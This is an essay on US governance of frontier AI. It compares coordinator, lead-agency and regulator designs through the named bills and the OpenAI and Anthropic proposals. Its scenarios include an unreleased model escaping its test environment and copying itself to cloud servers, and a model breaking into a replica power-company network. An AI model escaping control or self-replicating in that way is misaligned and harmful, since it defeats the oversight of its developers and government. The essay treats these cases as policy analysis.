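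In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a coordinating body, the Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the vice president and run day to day by an assistant to the president. Its main purpose was to keep the United States ahead in technology, and President Biden did not set it up. In the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues proposed a regulator, an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department under a new under secretary. Congress never passed the bill, but most later bills also assign this work to Commerce.

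### Three ways to coordinate

The lightest design is an adviser to the president with a small team on the National Security Council (NSC) staff. Its supporters value speed and dislike new agencies. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said in May 2026 that nobody in the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says*. He indicated that Scott Bessent, Sean Cairncross and Susie Wiles were coordinating the work, but two of the three had lost their jobs by the end of November.

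The closest bill to this design is H.R. 5388, which would give the president 30 days to produce a national AI action plan through the science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. It lets someone else take over the special adviser's part, which is sensible now that David Sacks has left. But it puts three officials in charge of one plan, and writing a plan doesn't make an official responsible for the risk afterward.

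A stronger version would be a Senate-confirmed AI director heading an office that Congress creates in the Executive Office of the President. The law on the National Cyber Director is the obvious template, and turnover among the White House's leads on AI risk strengthens the Solarium Commission's case for a permanent office. An improved version of that law would give the director a right to see test results, a small fund for urgent tests, certification power over a few budget items, and a deputy who takes over automatically.

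Congress could instead widen the mandate of the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), and Frazier has suggested wording for the change. The president could begin before Congress acts, because section 1752 already lets him give the director other functions. Horizon notes that ONCD reportedly led much of the drafting of the June 2026 AI order, while the NSC's cyber staff were not central to it. However, nothing about the office prepares it to deal with AI-designed pathogens.

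### Plans for a lead agency

OpenAI made a detailed case for a lead agency in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed his order. The company argues that democratic governments should decide how fast AI advances but don't yet know enough about what is happening to decide well. It proposes making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) permanent and giving it faster hiring, classified computing and a director who reports to the Commerce Secretary or another cabinet official.

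Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit their most capable models for testing before release. CAISI could recommend fixes but not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

OpenAI prefers CAISI to the National Security Agency (NSA), which leads testing under Trump's order. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, pointed out that CAISI already works with the main developers. He also worried that a classified benchmark would leave companies unsure when a model is powerful enough to need review, according to a Politico story reposted on Simple News Channel. Dean Ball, whom Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, argued that mostly unclassified testing by civilians would keep the process from becoming a licensing regime.

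Congress already has draft text for part of this plan. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, would write CAISI into law and have the Commerce Secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). AI Brief (2026) puts the proposed funding at $100 million a year, almost six times what the White House requested for ONCD in fiscal 2027.

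In a commentary on OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that has the same title, Khan (2026) argues that the rule about missed deadlines would make the mandatory test only as strong as CAISI's capacity. OpenAI's plan also needs a coordinator but doesn't name one. The White House would organize staff and support for CAISI from across the government, and someone would have to make the Pentagon lend its experts.

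Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would choose the Energy Department instead. Its laboratories were the first to run leading AI models in classified settings, as Horizon notes, and their staff know a great deal about nuclear and biological weapons. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up a testing program and 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, but the bill itself provides no money.

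The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes close to a licensing law. Developers could not release a model unless they took part in the program and handed over whatever the Secretary requested to run it, including the model's weights. Fines for breaking these rules would start at $1 million a day. But a developer that cooperated could legally release a model even if it did badly in every test. The bill's definitions are also very broad. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any AI system behaving contrary to its instructions, which would cover a chatbot that writes six lines when the user asked for five.

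### Plans for a regulator

Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block AI systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company, and would limit how fast companies use AI to build better AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the blocking power would cover internal training and use as well as public releases, and that the government would follow a defined process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Agencies or private organizations that they license could do the testing.

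Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that all covered developers would have to publish reports on new models and disclose serious incidents. Only the very largest developers would need a licensed private evaluator to judge whether their safety practices were good enough.

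An office in Commerce would have to run this system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, lists the office's duties, which include licensing the evaluators, reading every incident report, revising the thresholds and advising the Secretary on emergency orders. The essay argues that the Act does too little to establish an office with these duties.

Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill that would make it much harder to stop a model. Under the terms described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could act only against an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order, and no other department could suspend a model.

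A regulator would also be the hardest option to get through Congress. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at Michigan, thought Republicans might cooperate after seeing the results of doing nothing. John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a Senate bill, but Bot Mutiny notes that Maria Cantwell and some safety groups want the government to have a larger role in reviewing models. Appointing an adviser or expanding ONCD's job would not have to wait for legislation.

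The comparison below fills in some details that the proposals leave open. For example, the last row adds a White House liaison to the bills' design, because a regulator in Commerce would need someone to speak for it in White House meetings.

| Design | Access | Law | Budget | Staff | Working powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential adviser | Best, while the president is interested | None needed | None | Perhaps six, mostly on loan | Calls meetings and presses secretaries |
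| Confirmed AI director | Up to the president, apart from a right to attend NSC meetings | New statute | About $11 million, a test fund, and certification of a few items | About 35 | Sets deadlines, receives test results, takes disputes to the president |
| Wider cyber office | Up to the president | Presidential order, or changes to section 1752 | $17.1 million requested for 2027; comments on other budgets | 55 requested for 2027, mostly for cyber | Reviews, recommends and convenes |
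| Lead agency | Through a cabinet secretary | New statute | $100 million a year for CAISI in the House draft; none in the Energy bill | Its own testers | Tests models; can't direct other departments |
| Regulator with a liaison | Through the Commerce Secretary; little for the liaison | New statute | Fees and appropriations | An office in Commerce, private evaluators, two or three people in the White House | Can stop a model; can't direct other departments |

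### A model escapes on a Friday night

Representative Erin Houchin supported the FRONTIER Act partly because a model had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. She argued in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) that such incidents shouldn't stay "behind closed doors".

Suppose a developer phones the government at 6 p.m. on a Friday to report that an unreleased model broke out of a test and copied itself to a cloud company's servers. The developer has deleted the copies it found but isn't sure it found them all, and it wants to keep using the original for its own research. Assume each design is already in place. The times are rough guesses.

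A presidential adviser could have the FBI, NSA, Commerce and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on a secure call by 8 p.m. By midnight, the FBI could ask the cloud company for logs, and CISA could order civilian agencies to cut off the affected service. Any secretary who disagreed could appeal to the president. No one would have clear authority to order the developer to stop using the original. The president could phone the company's chief executive, which would probably work. The president could also have Commerce send another export letter, but it would restrict only foreigners.

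An AI director would probably hold the same call at about the same time, but would be better prepared on Saturday morning, when somebody has to check the developer's account of the missing copies. The director would have a written plan, an agreed lead for dealing with the developer, and borrowed experts who already had clearances. An adviser with six staff would still be looking for those people. The national security adviser could slow the director down by running a separate meeting, and the developer could refuse the director as easily as it could refuse the adviser with six staff.

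The wider cyber office would do nearly as well that night if officials treated the escape as a break-in, because roles for responding to cyberattacks already exist. But it would take longer, perhaps until Monday, to find someone who could judge whether the model was likely to try again.

CAISI might not hear about the incident. OpenAI's paper asks companies to report incidents "involving deployed models", and this model had not been released, so the developer's lawyers could argue that the duty didn't apply. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not require incident reports, although the Energy Secretary could demand information once someone told the department. If the lead agency heard on Friday, its testers could start work on Saturday and would probably understand the model better than anyone else in government, but they could not make CISA or the FBI act.

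Only the regulator could clearly stop the developer from using the original. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding, perhaps by Saturday evening. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days. Final orders would generally last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew them. A company that disobeyed would risk fines of up to $10 million a day.

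Anthropic's draft would be slower. An independent evaluator would first have to finish an assessment. It would then have up to 72 hours to report an imminent risk to Commerce, which would go to court. Even with a fast judge, this could easily take a week. The judge might also refuse Commerce's request, because a model loose on one company's servers may not threaten 50 people or $1 billion.

The FBI and CISA would have to find the missing copies, since even the fastest order to the developer wouldn't locate them. The regulator's only help in getting the two agencies to work together would be a White House liaison with no power over either.

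### Two agencies disagree about a release

In the next case, a developer plans to release a model in ten days. CAISI finds the model's safeguards adequate. NSA gets the model to break into a replica of a power company's network and wants a delay.

| Design | Who acts, in order | Who can block | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential adviser | The adviser collects both results; the deputies meet, then the principals, then the president decides | Either department, by objecting at each stage | 5 to 10 days |
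| Confirmed AI director | The director gets both results in writing and pays a third laboratory to repeat the disputed test; one paper goes to the principals and the president | Either department, by appealing to the president | 7 to 10 days |
| Wider cyber office | The same, but the director has to borrow the laboratory and the money | The same, plus whoever lends the laboratory | 10 to 14 days |
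| Lead agency, as OpenAI proposes | CAISI considers NSA's result and publishes its own finding; the developer decides | No agency; the president could ask the developer to wait | 1 to 3 days |
| Regulator with a liaison | The liaison brings NSA's result to Commerce; the Secretary signs an emergency order or doesn't | The Secretary, by not signing; possibly a court | 1 to 3 days, then any lawsuit |

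The lead agency is fast because one side of the dispute settles it. If CAISI missed something that NSA found, nobody could overrule CAISI before the release. Part of NSA's evidence would also be secret, so the public finding might leave out the most worrying test. Anthropic's draft settles the dispute by law in much the same way, since only Commerce could ask for a suspension. That would protect developers from contradictory orders, but it would help the public only if Commerce listened to the right agency.

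An AI director would probably produce the best decision, because a third laboratory could find out why the two tests disagreed. But the decision would take most of the ten days, and if the president then favored a delay, the director could only ask the developer to wait. The Commerce Secretary might not be able to help, since a model that can break into one power company may not count as an "imminent catastrophic risk".

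The cyber office would have trouble acting as referee while Jay Clayton is its acting director, because he also oversees NSA's intelligence work.

### A president who isn't interested

On January 20, 2029, a new president takes office who has nothing against managing AI risk but never thinks about it.

The adviser leaves at noon, when the new president takes office, and the staff on loan return to their agencies over the next few weeks. The adviser's files go to the National Archives with the outgoing president's other records. The arrangement ends without anyone having to decide to end it, and within a month there may be no one left who remembers what each developer promised.

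A confirmed director would probably leave that day too, but the deputy would take over and the permanent staff would stay. The new president could leave the director's job empty for years and ignore the office, but Congress would normally have funded it through September. A serious decline would therefore take nine months or more, which would give members of Congress who received the office's reports some chance of noticing. The pandemic office shows that they might still be unable to do anything.

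ONCD would also survive, but its AI work might not. Every White House has to deal with hackers, so a director who had lost half the staff would move the AI specialists to cybersecurity. This could happen within a few months and without a public announcement.

The president could disable OpenAI's version of CAISI without asking Congress to repeal anything. OpenAI's plan lets developers release a model if CAISI misses its deadline because it lacks people or equipment. If the Commerce Secretary stopped replacing testers who left, the mandatory test would become optional within a year or two. This seems to be the weakest part of the plan. A better rule would let the developer release the model only after an independent evaluator had tested it in CAISI's place.

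Neglect might have the opposite effect under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. It sets no deadline for testing a model and doesn't specify what a developer may do if the program never tests it. Companies might then be unsure whether they could legally release anything, and would complain to the president until he paid attention. In any case, the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

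The liaison would be removed within hours, but the regulator would keep more of its effect than the other designs because much of the FRONTIER Act imposes duties on companies. The largest developers would still need private evaluators, and GAO would still report to Congress each year on whether those evaluators were independent of the industry. But the emergency power would be useless if the Secretary never signed an order, and the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision leaves Congress little room to give the power to someone the president can't fire.

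State laws could partly make up for this neglect if Congress left them in force. Khan warns that if Congress overrides them before the federal system works, neither state nor federal law will protect the public, and an uninterested president could create the same gap later. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. A single national standard would be simpler for developers, but public protection would then depend on federal officials doing their jobs.

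### Few companies, fast change and private facts

The record of cyber coordinators is only a partial guide to these cases. CISA alone deals with 16 sectors of infrastructure and a huge number of companies, while Khan counts roughly five leading AI developers, few enough for a coordinator to contact them all quickly. Khan therefore suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new market of private evaluators, which would have very few customers. Having so few developers also makes each one harder to confront, because the government may be relying on that company's models to defend the same networks that an escaped model could attack.

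AI also changes too quickly for the timetables in some bills. One House bill, summarized in PolicyRisk's *AI for America Act*, would require the White House science office to deliver a national plan by July 2027 and update it at least every two years. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Energy Secretary could change that definition only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving the new one. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the bill's testing program might not be able to test them for a year or more.

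Much of the important information is private and exists before there is a finished model to test. In *Send Them In*, Leicht argues that some of the worst risks come from how a company sets up its training, so the critical moment for the government may come long before release. He wants a few outsiders placed permanently inside each company to read its internal messages and question its executives. Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators of this kind. In the Friday case, such an evaluator could have told the government about the missing copies before the developer's lawyers had agreed on what to report.

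Such an evaluator might still not know how to measure the danger. Khan points out that there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or how close AI is to improving itself without human help. A regulator that has to approve every model needs some way to tell safe models from dangerous ones. A coordinator can work with more uncertainty because it can present conflicting judgments to the president.

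### One office to promote and restrain

An AI official would probably have to help AI companies succeed and also tell them to stop, whereas the National Cyber Director has no duty to help hackers. Trump's June order has both innovation and security in its title. The Commerce Department tests models and also promotes American industry, and the Energy Department would test products that it also wants to use for its own science and weapons work.

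Congress tried this combination in 1954, when it gave the Atomic Energy Commission the jobs of encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics came to believe that the commission's support for nuclear power kept it from regulating reactors properly, and Congress abolished it in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety regulation. The job of promoting nuclear energy eventually went to the Energy Department, where Hawley and Blumenthal would now put AI testing.

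There is a decent case for keeping the two jobs together. A hospital that can't get a model to patch its software is also at risk, so an official who thinks only about restraint could do harm. An office known for blocking things may also get fewer invitations to meetings. The president has to weigh growth against safety, so a coordinator who advises on only one of them isn't much help.

That case is convincing for a coordinator, whose job is to weigh arguments like the Treasury Secretary's for a release and NSA's for a delay, but not for a tester. A tester has to report whether the model broke into the network, and the answer shouldn't depend on whether the company is ahead of its Chinese rivals. This is a problem for the lead agency design, because CAISI's director would report to a Commerce Secretary who wants American models to sell well. Publishing the test results, with secret details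 removed, would help.

### Capture and concentrated power

Companies would have many ways to influence any of these offices. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop some of its methods with the developers it tests. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence by "the most technically capable party before it", which will usually be a developer. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. But an evaluator with only five possible customers would still know that it could lose next year's work if it wrote a harsh report. The regulator could reduce this pressure by collecting the fees and choosing the evaluator itself.

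The companies also wrote much of what has been proposed. OpenAI proposed an agency that can't block its releases, and Anthropic, whose models Commerce restricted in June, proposed that Commerce should have to convince a judge before imposing restrictions. Each proposal suits the company that made it. That doesn't make either one wrong, but Congress would be better able to judge them if it had its own experts. A coordinator whose staff came mainly from these companies would also have difficulty judging their proposals.

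A president could also misuse a strong office. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could collect the weights of every leading American model. A foreign spy could then steal them all from one place instead of five, and an unscrupulous administration would hold all of them. That matters because, as LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* explains, soldiers and civil servants can object to what a president wants, but AI systems that replaced them might not. A power to suspend models could be abused more simply, by threatening a company whose chief executive had criticized the president.

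Dividing the work among several people would make this harder. Testers could report what they found, the Commerce Secretary could decide whether to act, a judge could review the order, and the coordinator could see all of it but have no power to issue the order. But if the judge had to approve the order first, the developer in the Friday case could have kept using its escaped model for another week. Letting the Secretary act first and the judge review the order within a few days would be much faster, although a company would lose those days of business if the Secretary was wrong.
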